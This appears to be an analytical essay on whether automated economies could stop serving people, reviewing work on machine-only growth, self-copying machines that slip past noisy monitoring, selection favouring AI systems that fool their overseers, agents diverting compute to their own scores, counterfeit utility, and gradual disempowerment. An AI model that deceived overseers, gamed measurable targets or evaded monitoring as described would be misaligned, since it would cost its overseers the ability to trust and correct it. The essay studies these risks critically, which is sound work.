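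Economists normally treat people as agents and machines as objects. What people use up is consumption, and what machines use up is investment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction. In his model, people and machines both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply services. Their behaviour follows rules, which economists call preferences in one case and technology in the other. Their numbers change over time according to how much they absorb. The accounts then balance like this:

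resources people absorb + resources machines absorb = total output

The first term in the equation doesn't have to be large, although the objection about missing buyers assumes it does. If production can do without human labour, that term can be zero and machines can absorb everything produced.

Korinek finds that unproductive machines compete with people for resources, but that more machines can support more people if the machines are productive enough. The danger comes from resources in fixed supply, such as land or some kinds of energy. Machines could gain a growing share of these within the market, by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside it, by extracting payments or using force. Computer viruses are his example of programs that already take resources without paying. He suggests protections including a guaranteed income and property rights reserved for people.

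An article by the Darden School of Business quotes Korinek as concluding that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible". The model supports "by the machines", but "for the machines" is harder to justify. Korinek notes that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious, but that alone doesn't make the machine a beneficiary, just as burning gas doesn't make a boiler one.

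His present-day examples, Google and Facebook, aren't very convincing either. According to the Darden article, technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and he sees this as resources going to the machines' own advancement. But people used those servers to search for things, advertisers paid to reach those people, and shareholders collected the profits.

### How fast machines could multiply

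John von Neumann, in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945; first presented at Princeton in 1932), worked out how fast an economy can grow when it makes goods from other goods. People appear in his model only as workers, whose food and other necessities count as inputs, much like fuel. All other income goes back into production. Removing the workers' necessities from the list of inputs is enough to turn this into a machine-only economy.

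Suppose the economy makes two things, machines and power, and uses up some of each every period:

| To make | Machines used up | Power used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 unit of power | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An output of 4 machines and 3 units of power then needs:

machines: 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2

power: 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5

The economy's output is exactly twice its input. If producers reinvest everything, they make 8 machines and 6 units of power in the next period, then 16 and 12, and so on, even though no person consumes anything.

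The producers have no trouble finding buyers, because they buy from each other. Suppose a machine and a unit of power each sell for £1 and take 50p worth of inputs to make, so producers double their money every period. Together they earn £7 by selling 4 machines and 3 units of power, and they spend it on those same 4 machines and 3 units, which are the inputs they need to double production.

Von Neumann proved that, under his assumptions, technology alone determines how fast such an economy grows, and the interest rate equals the growth rate. Here both are 100% per period. Such an economy need not grow, however. If every process in the table needed twice as much of every input for the same output, the economy could only replace itself. Producers also need to make goods in the right proportions, because any good they overproduce has a price of zero.

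People can be added by letting them take a share c of everything produced, for example as household robots and electricity. What remains for reinvestment is 1 − c, so the growth factor becomes 2(1 − c). If output today is 100 units, people consume:

| Share people take | Growth factor | Today | After 3 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 10 | 58 | 3,570 |
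| 25% | 1.5 | 25 | 84 | 1,442 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

People who take a tenth of the output overtake those who take half within three periods. A small human share is therefore not bad in itself, as long as growth continues and people eventually get the goods. But von Neumann assumed that the supply of land and other natural resources could grow without limit. Korinek warns that if it can't, machines and people may compete for these resources.

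Luxemburg would have pointed out that all of this could still be only arithmetic on paper. In 2026, a researcher at Coefficient Giving who writes as djbinder tried the calculation for a real economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Djbinder used the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, for 398 industries. He or she added available data on the industries' buildings and equipment and, in the calculation, replaced all human workers with robots and computers. Each robot costs $30,000, which it would earn back in about six weeks by working almost around the clock at a wage of $30 an hour.

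Such an economy could double in about 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, or in about nine months if they never stopped. (At a growth rate of 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years.) These figures allow for poorer ores and the time it takes to put up buildings, but they assume that nobody consumes anything. Under one standard rule for dividing output between consumption and investment, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. The economy would also have far more mining, metal and machinery than today's and far fewer services, and djbinder expects the change to take several years.

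This is a reasonable answer to Luxemburg, but the estimate assumes robots that can do every physical job, and the tables can't show whether anyone will build them. The price of the robots matters much less, because the main limit is how fast factories can make more factories. Fuel could be a more serious problem. By djbinder's reckoning, building up four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining oil, and an economy running on solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly.

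### Why owners would keep reinvesting

So a machine economy looks feasible if the robots are good enough. Whether it is likely depends on who would own it and why they would never want any of its output for themselves.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for systems that do a worker's job but that people can own and accumulate like other capital. These systems would start out with owners, and most owners eventually want to spend some of what they earn. HET Website's reference page *Von Neumann System* shows that growth in the model equals the interest rate only if owners consume none of their profits. In the example, profits are half of output, so owners who spent half their profits would consume a quarter of output, and the growth factor would fall from 2 to 1.5.

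An owner could still have reasons to wait. In the example, she can in every period have twice as much in the next one by spending nothing now. A person who reasoned like this forever would never get anything, but people grow old and eventually spend their money or leave it to somebody who will. Companies and funds don't grow old, so an endowment whose rules required it to reinvest everything could carry on for as long as its agents followed those rules, as could Dan-Cohen's company that owns itself.

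Rivalry is a more ordinary reason. Djbinder gives the example of two countries of equal size, one of which reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much. A government that feared its neighbour might keep putting off its citizens' consumption without ever ceasing to care about them. Its citizens would consume almost nothing that the factories made, but they might well want the protection, so even a human share close to zero wouldn't prove that the economy had stopped serving people. (Whether competition would also favour machines that serve other machines is a separate question.)

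An automated economy can also invest too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for old age. As software lasts longer, the economy needs fewer new programmers, so wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below its starting point, because the country's buildings and equipment have run down. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Automation alone doesn't lead to runaway growth, since much depends on who receives the income and what they do with it.

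### Production that follows what people buy

If a fully automated economy could run with or without human customers, its designers would need some way to keep it serving them. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, proposes that it should maximise human consumption weighted by price:

total value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the amount of the first good that reaches consumers, and p₁ is the price at which they would buy exactly that amount. Goods that only machines use have a price of zero in this sum, so making more of them raises the sum only if it leads to something that people buy.

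McAllester draws on the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that such an economy can assign "shadow prices" to the goods that consumers never see. If every process in use breaks even at these prices and no unused process would make a profit, no small change would improve production. Separate agents that pursue profit can therefore organize production without a central planner.

Suppose that people in the machines-and-power economy buy power at £1 a unit but have no use for machines. Each unit of power also needs one plot of land, and there are 100 plots. The economy makes 100 units of power and 50 machines in each period. All the machines and 25 units of power go back into production, and people buy the other 75 units. A machine's shadow price is 37.5p, which is what its inputs cost, and the use of a plot is worth 75p. If people stopped wanting power, then power, machines and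 land would all be worthless.

In von Neumann's economy, machines have a price although no person wants anything. Each producer buys its inputs, sells its output and covers its costs, just as it would in an economy that serves people's wants. An agent that looked only at its own accounts couldn't tell which kind of economy it was working in, so the profitability of a chain of agents is poor evidence that the chain ends with a person.

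The same example shows the main weakness of McAllester's condition. People pay £75 for their power, and the landowners receive all of that money. Since nobody earns a wage, only the landowners can afford power, unless the others have some other income. McAllester acknowledges that his rule gives rich people more "voting power", although poor people's needs are more pressing, but he sets the problem aside.

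On Imas's island, the condition could hold fully while 100 people starved. The economy would still benefit people, but only the ten owners, who would get the 200 items they wanted. A hungry worker with no money wouldn't affect any price, so feeding her would add nothing to the total.

McAllester suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's does. People couldn't sell their shares, so they couldn't lose them through bad luck or a swindle and be left with nothing to live on. Either policy would make the condition much more attractive, though neither follows from it.

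The economy also has to keep meeting the condition as it changes, and McAllester says its designers would have to watch for ways it could drift. Market prices might help prevent drift. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a score their owners don't value, much as OpenAI's agents cared about their scorer in July. When agents divert computing power to the score, firms have less use for workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining hour of useful computing more profitable, so agents have a reason to divert less.

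This restraint has limits. Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. Such a disaster would wipe out the profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes the scores more attractive relative to profits. An economy can therefore get stuck with heavy diversion because agents expect each other to divert. Pinter finds only a little diversion at his central settings, but he got those settings by asking language models for plausible values, so they aren't very reliable. An agent that didn't care about profit at all would have no reason to respond to prices.

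In Pinter's basic model, the restraint works through human wages, which a fully automated economy wouldn't have. But he finds that with two industries, the prices of goods can have a similar effect if buyers can't easily replace one industry's product with the other's.

### The hollow economy

An economy can also become less useful to people while they remain its owners and customers. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Hollow Economy" for one in which measured output rises sharply while its usefulness to people falls. This happens because agents get cheaper so quickly that people cannot keep up with checking their work. Some of the unchecked work meets every measurable target but does not do what people wanted, which Catalini and colleagues call "counterfeit utility". One of their examples is a tutoring program that gets excellent ratings from students by giving them the answers.

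They calculate the waste as

waste = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work that people can verify) × amount of agents' work

where alignment is 1 if the agents do exactly what people intend. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and alignment is 0.9. The waste is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 units. If the agents' work grows to 1,000 units while the verified share falls to 30% and alignment to 0.7, the waste is 210 units, about a fifth of the total instead of a twenty-fifth. This waste uses real electricity, equipment and labour, which are then unavailable for people's consumption or for useful investment. Past a certain point, each additional agent uses up more than it contributes.

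Catalini and colleagues expect GDP to boom in the meantime as agents carry out huge numbers of transactions. Not all of those transactions would count, because GDP leaves out goods and services that firms use up in making other things. Two agents could sell each other reports all day without adding to it. But statisticians count software as investment, so if a company paid for a large program that turned out to be useless, GDP would still go up. GDP would also grow in von Neumann's economy, doubling every period, but it would consist entirely of investment. Household consumption is a better guide to whether people are benefiting, although it wouldn't reveal the problem with the tutoring program, which parents might be happily paying for.

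A firm that keeps buying useless work loses money, so it has a reason to stop. The hollow economy is therefore most plausible where buyers can't tell that the work is bad, or where somebody else pays for the damage. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and they expect firms to spend much more on checking if the law makes them pay for their agents' failures. They also recommend better tools for inspecting agents' work and simulated practice for people who no longer learn by doing the work. They don't measure how much work people can currently verify, so we can't tell from their model how close any economy is to becoming hollow. A hollow economy would still require much less than a machine-only one, because it could arise from a lot of work that nobody checks properly, without robots that can run a mine.

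Catalini and colleagues add that the waste might not count as waste if AI systems are humanity's successors. In their measure of welfare, they give the waste a weight between 0, for people who regard AI as a tool, and 1, for people who regard AI as the next generation. This doesn't fit well with their own definition of the waste as work that failed to do what people wanted. A program with a hidden flaw doesn't become useful to an AI system just because it was useless to the person who ordered it.

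## Whether competition favours machines that serve other machines

A machine-only economy could sustain itself through its own purchases, but that doesn't explain why people would let one develop. Selection may be one reason. If some machines put more of their output into making machines like themselves, there will be more of those machines next year, whether or not anybody wanted them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) asks whether a competitive market would limit the spread of such machines.

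### Machines that copy their own software

In the model, each firm runs one machine, which lasts for one period. The firm decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software then divides the output according to a single number, h. The first h units become new machines, and the rest becomes goods for people. The machine copies its software onto every machine it makes. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine, but they can't rewrite the software. The total supply of electricity is fixed.

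Suppose each machine produces 1.5 units and the standard software has h = 1. Each machine then makes one replacement for itself and half a unit of goods for people, and the number of machines stays the same. Now suppose a copying error gives one machine in a hundred an h of 1.05. These variants make 1.05 machines and 0.45 units of goods. If nothing holds them back, the ratio of variants to standard machines grows by 5% every period:

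ratio after 100 periods = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.05¹⁰⁰ = about 1.33

The variants' share of all machines rises from 10% after 50 periods to about 57%, and then to 94% after 150 periods. They spread only because they make more copies; they don't want anything, and nobody prefers them.

A bias of 5% eventually leaves people with nothing, because the machines share a fixed supply of electricity. Without that limit, people would lose little. Even if every machine were a variant, each would still make 0.45 units for people instead of 0.5. But after 100 periods, every 100 machines have become about 230, and they have to share the same power, so each produces less than 1.5 units. The software still takes its 1.05 units first, so the whole loss comes out of people's share. Once a machine can produce only 1.05 units, people get nothing. The number of machines keeps rising until each has just enough power to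 make one replacement.

The calculation also leaves out prices, which might stop the variants long before that.

### What the market can see

Suppose goods sell for £1 a unit, a standard machine costs £1, and each firm spends 50p on electricity. A firm with a standard machine takes in £1.50 and spends £1.50, so it breaks even, as firms do in this kind of model.

If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for a variant. A firm that has one would earn 45p from its goods and nothing from its 1.05 new machines. After paying for electricity it would lose 5p, so it does better to leave the machine switched off. The variants die out without any law against them. (Perfect transparency makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Ely and Szentes also describe an equilibrium in which every machine sells for £1, and there the variants spread in full view.)

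If buyers can't tell machines apart, a variant costs as much as any other machine. A firm that has one still earns £1.50, with 45p from goods and £1.05 from machines, so it has no reason to use less electricity, and the only stable outcome is the one in which people get nothing.

Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic. Buyers see a reading of how many machines the seller's machine made, but the reading contains an error, which never exceeds some limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1. A standard machine then always reads between 0.9 and 1.1, and a reading above 1.1 exposes a variant. Ely and Szentes give the market the benefit of the doubt by supposing that an exposed machine's offspring are all destroyed. The variants then grow by

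growth factor = h × chance of an acceptable reading

If small errors are more likely than large ones, and the likelihood falls in a straight line to zero at 0.1, the results are:

| h of the variant | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

The market gets rid of the 5% variant but not the 1% variant. Halving the deviation halves the gain in copies but cuts the risk of exposure to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always produces a net gain. This is true however precise the readings are, unless they are perfect. Ely and Szentes therefore conclude that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and human consumption is zero.

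The theorem doesn't cover how long this would take. With the errors in the table, a 1% variant that starts as one machine in a hundred needs about 930 periods to become half of all machines. If the readings were ten times as precise, the fastest-spreading variant would need about 92,000 periods. If a period is a day, those times are about two and a half years and 250 years. Better monitoring therefore helps a great deal, even though it can't make the good outcome stable.

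The theorem also depends on the likelihood of an error falling smoothly to zero as its size nears the limit. If an error of 0.09 were just as likely as an error of 0.01, the market would expose the 1% variant 5% of the time, and the variant's share would shrink. Larger errors probably are rarer in reality, but many kinds of error have no sharp limit. In that case no reading could prove that a machine was a variant, so buyers in the model would never mark one down. Real buyers would be suspicious of an unlikely reading even if it wasn't impossible. They could also ask for the readings of the machine's parent and grandparent, whereas Ely and Szentes's buyers look at only one generation. The average of a few hundred readings would show a 1% bias that a single reading hides.

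### Changing the assumptions

The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the paper as a proper model of claims that people usually make in words. He suggested three changes to it in a Marginal Revolution post, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*.

One response is to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. Cowen thinks rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Those costs would probably limit the number of machines, but standard machines would face the same costs, so a variant could still overtake them.

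Cowen also wants a wider choice of contracts between people and machines, because in the draft people's only response to detecting a variant is to destroy it. An employer who can't watch a salesman all day pays him a commission, and something similar might work for machines. But it would work only on machines that respond to rewards, and a reward wouldn't make software that sends a fixed number of units to new machines send fewer. Cowen's suggestion therefore fits agents that pursue goals much better than it fits the machines in the model.

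His last suggestion is to allow variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. These could keep the number of machines down, as foxes do with rabbits, but it isn't obvious that people would get the electricity this would free.

The assumption of inheritance seems more important than any of these. A factory that makes computers doesn't determine what software they will run, and a firm could wipe out the variants in each generation by reinstalling the standard software on every new machine. Besides robots that build robots, Ely and Szentes mention AI systems that help to train other AI systems. Inheritance is more plausible there, because a model can pass on a bias that its developers don't know about and so can't overwrite.

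The people in the model also have no government. When machines have taken everything, machines and electricity both sell for nothing, so no single firm gains by switching its machines off, even though people as a group would gain a lot if machines were switched off. If h had reached only 1.05, a government could scrap the surplus machines every period, and each remaining machine would go on making 0.45 units for people. Voters without food would presumably demand this. The model shows fairly convincingly that prices alone may not contain machines that copy themselves, but it doesn't show that people would end up with nothing.

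### Natural selection or breeding

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, and that this will make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some of the differences help them survive and multiply, and their offspring inherit those differences. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces creatures that look after themselves at others' expense, so Hendrycks expects it to produce AI systems that do the same to people.

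Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. For many generations, people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and dogs became mostly meek and obedient. The outcome of selection depends on who does the selecting. A species is domesticated rather than feral when people control its reproduction, and by that test today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection works on small inherited changes.

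Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

Like breeders, developers can select only on what they see, so a clever system might behave well in order to be chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so such deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could explain it only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never noticed and selected against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

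A possible reason comes from Ely and Szentes's third case, in which the variants that spread are those that differ too little to be noticed. A breeder can guard against this by comparing each new generation with the original stock as well as with its parents. This requires somebody to keep the original stock and continue testing the right trait.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows how deception could spread even if no AI system starts out selfish. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. Success needn't increase over time, since a system can design a successor worse than itself. But Harris proves that if success has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, the population concentrates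 on the most successful type it can reach.

Suppose people allocate computing power by scoring each system, and a system's score is its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by fooling them. A system that scores 8 for usefulness and 2 for deception beats an equally useful honest one. Selection therefore favours both usefulness and deception, even though people remain in charge and want only usefulness. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He regards his model as a first attempt because it leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adapt their designs to how people behave.

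Objective criteria can cause problems too, by leaving something out. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, bred agents under two such criteria. Each market had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. They answered sums with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (roughly a fragment of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions that a language model had rewritten from a successful agent's.

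After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. The second market charged for tokens, and working through a sum uses tokens, so it favoured agents that guessed. The agents couldn't have planned this, because they had no memory and didn't know the rules. In a third set of runs, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, and accuracy drifted upwards if anything, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the fall.

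This result supports Hendrycks's claim that a market can select for a trait nobody chose, but it doesn't show that the trait will be selfishness. The researchers set the rules and did the copying themselves, so the agents were what Boudry and Friederich call domesticated. Real customers who got nine wrong answers out of ten would switch to another provider. The traits to worry about are the ones customers can't check, and being hard to check also makes them harder to study.

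In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning about evolution in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry accepts the distinction in his Quillette reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon AI systems might control their own copying. Ely and Szentes's machines already do, so they are feral by this test, even though people can switch them off.

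### Companies that deal only with each other

People could lose their place even if no machine ever copied itself. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that supply each other. It goes like this:

1. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers let it run more and more of the firm. Companies that refuse fall behind.
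2. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities trade mostly with each other, because they close deals faster than companies run by people. With robot factories, they eventually need nothing from anyone else.
3. The software begins to write its own upgrades, and the remaining staff retire on generous terms.
4. People get plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions, and with prices so low they can't show that consumers have suffered any harm.
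5. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and if one wanders off the rest carry on, so talking to one of them won't change where the group eats. He argues that fixing or shutting down one company likewise wouldn't be enough if competition pushed all the others in the same direction.

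In the first three steps, people lose their jobs as operators and much of their control as principals. At step 4 they are still the beneficiaries, and probably better off than ever. The story therefore depends on how step 5 leads to step 6, which it barely explains. If a company's software really worked for its shareholders, the shareholders could ask for their dividends in drinking water, and the company would then have a strong reason to protect the reservoirs.

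Part of Critch's answer is that the software never quite worked for the shareholders. Its real objectives are trained numbers that nobody can read, and they produced good business results early on. If so, the trading between companies hides the drift and makes it harder to reverse, but doesn't cause it.

Competition can reduce the share of the economy held by companies that serve people. Suppose half the companies reinvest everything and the other half, otherwise identical, set aside 1% of their resources each period for their owners. After 100 periods, the companies that pay their owners make up only about 27% of the economy. Even a small cost of serving people therefore matters if it continues long enough. But those companies may still be growing, and so may the income they pay their owners. A rule requiring every company to set aside the same 1% would remove the disadvantage.

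In the version with automated banks, Critch explains why such a rule might fail. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries ask for less to attract these companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then loosen their rules or lose importance. Countries have similarly undercut each other on corporation tax for decades, but the rate has not fallen to zero, and they have sometimes agreed on a minimum. For Critch's story to happen, governments would have to do worse than that for a long time.

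### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that things could go wrong even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of this is a by-product of dependence. Businesses need workers and customers, and in the United States workers receive about 60% of national income while consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Nobody has seen how these institutions behave when they don't need people, so it is easy to overlook how much the need matters.

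The loss of that need would work roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most work, and firms and governments that keep using people fall behind.
2. Wages make up less and less of all income. People have less to spend, so businesses pay less attention to what they want, and a strike no longer stops anything.
3. Governments collect their taxes from AI companies' profits instead of from wages. They have less reason to educate people or listen to them, and automated police and armies don't refuse orders.
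4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which removes obstacles to the earlier steps.
5. People's influence shrinks until they can no longer win it back.

The best evidence for step 3 comes from rentier states, which fund themselves with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. Norway is one exception. It found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions and most Norwegians still had jobs and paid taxes. This suggests that the order of events matters a good deal, though Norway's case doesn't show what would happen if people also lost their jobs.

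Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, pass on and read most of what circulates, that limit no longer holds. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would play the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people made Sydney famous, but the character spread partly because it was easy for models to imitate.

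The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, through dividends or a basic income, but most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them, and they have little say in it. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. People lose their place as principals in both cases, but in relative disempowerment they still benefit from part of the economy. The argument for relative disempowerment is considerably stronger because it requires only that people lose bargaining power, whereas absolute disempowerment also requires everyone who still controls resources to let the rest go without.

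*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent agents. If those teams are more productive but their output reflects the people's values less well, important work could drift away from human values before displacement is obvious, while people still do part of the work.

### Owners and voters

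The simplest reply is that people would still own the machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes companies that AI systems would run but that would have human owners, and considers whether this would hasten gradual disempowerment. It points out that an owner won't naturally let the company's money go on an AI's whims. (She might choose to pay a well-performing AI a kind of salary, which it could spend on its own goals.)

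Ownership protects people well as long as the property is worth something and the owner can tell what is happening to it. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own every firm and all the electricity, but both end up worthless. Kulveit and colleagues cite another objection by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of their descendants kept the house and a decent income, so the example illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. People who own no shares, the majority in most countries, would be in a much worse position than the aristocrats.

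*How to Count AIs* relies on politics to prevent other kinds of disempowerment, since people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are an encouraging example, because most of them no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections can continue but matter less and less, for example if politicians depend on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. They also warn that protecting people through the state can shift the problem instead of solving it. If AI profits pay for everyone's basic income, the government gains power over people just as they lose their economic leverage over it.

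That warning applies most to an income that a government can cut off at will. Officials would have less power over people whose income was protected by a constitution or came from shares they owned. But these protections still depend on courts and a government that respects them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems can own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because they reduce the gains from AI, which gives companies and countries a reason to avoid them. Compulsory oversight also becomes less effective as supervisors get worse at supervising.

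In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make things worse. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss.

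Jedlička is right that the scenario has few forces working against it, which makes its ending look more certain than it is. But resistance can fail. The machine-breakers lost, as he more or less concedes when he calls their direct impact short-lived. The writers had more leverage because studios couldn't yet make films without them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. They also think AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it started. If they are right, resistance has a much better chance early than late. Differences between countries help only if the countries that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't.

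Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have handed over many decisions and also lost every realistic way of getting their influence back. A town that lets software run its buses keeps control of them if the council can cancel the contract and somebody else can run the service. If the only other operator closed years ago and nobody remembers how to plan a timetable, the right to cancel gives the council little control.

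### Whether institutions ever served people well

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though far from completely. Many people would dispute even this qualified claim. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want, if only by coincidence.

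The history of slavery is a bigger difficulty for the argument. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Dependence gave the owners a reason to keep enslaved people alive and working, but not to serve those people's interests. Elsewhere, the ability to withhold labour by leaving, striking or refusing to fight seems to have helped workers, as do laws and movements that sometimes acted on behalf of people who couldn't withhold theirs.

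This objection could make the outlook better or worse. If law, voting and moral pressure provide much of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to institutions' dependence on people, that protection could continue after the jobs have gone, as it does for pensioners. But if institutions often ignore people even when they need them, people would enter a period of rapid automation with weaker protection than Kulveit and colleagues assume. In both cases, how much people would lose depends on which people could still make an institution change course once it no longer needed their work.

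## Proposed tests for delegating to agents

A son can call the town official who cut his elderly mother's care visits and argue with the decision. If three agents made the decision together, he may not know whom to call, and whoever answers may not know why the visits were cut.

In a hypothetical case, Marta, who is 84, lives alone in a town in the European Union. A carer comes every morning to help her wash and take her tablets, and every evening to help her to bed. At €25 a visit, this costs €350 a week. When the town's finance committee cuts the home-care budget, the town's budget agent tells a care company's planning agent to reduce the cost of Marta's care to €250 a week, which pays for ten visits. The planning agent keeps all seven morning visits because Marta takes her tablets then, and asks a staffing firm's scheduling agent to fill three evenings. Nobody comes on the other four evenings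 and Marta sleeps in her chair, although each agent reports that it has carried out its instructions in full.

No one is in the loop here. The committee is still the principal, since it set the budget and could raise it again. Marta is still the beneficiary, because the agents would have nothing to arrange if she moved in with her son. But she benefits less than she did. There are at least four ways to judge whether the town delegated this job properly, and they give different answers.

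### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons couldn't tell fighters from civilians, and that nobody would be responsible when they killed the wrong people. Some also thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide whether a person dies. Many of them agreed that people should keep meaningful control, but nobody had worked out exactly what that required.

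*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet. The conditions are based on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and know that he should go, but stay indoors. He lacks this kind of control because the mental process that keeps him indoors doesn't respond to his reasons for going out.

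The tracking condition applies this idea to machines. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wouldn't attack a building with children in it, her weapon tracks her reasons only if it would hold its fire when children were there. An attack on an empty building doesn't show that it would. A program can give the right answers and still fail this condition. One that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs.

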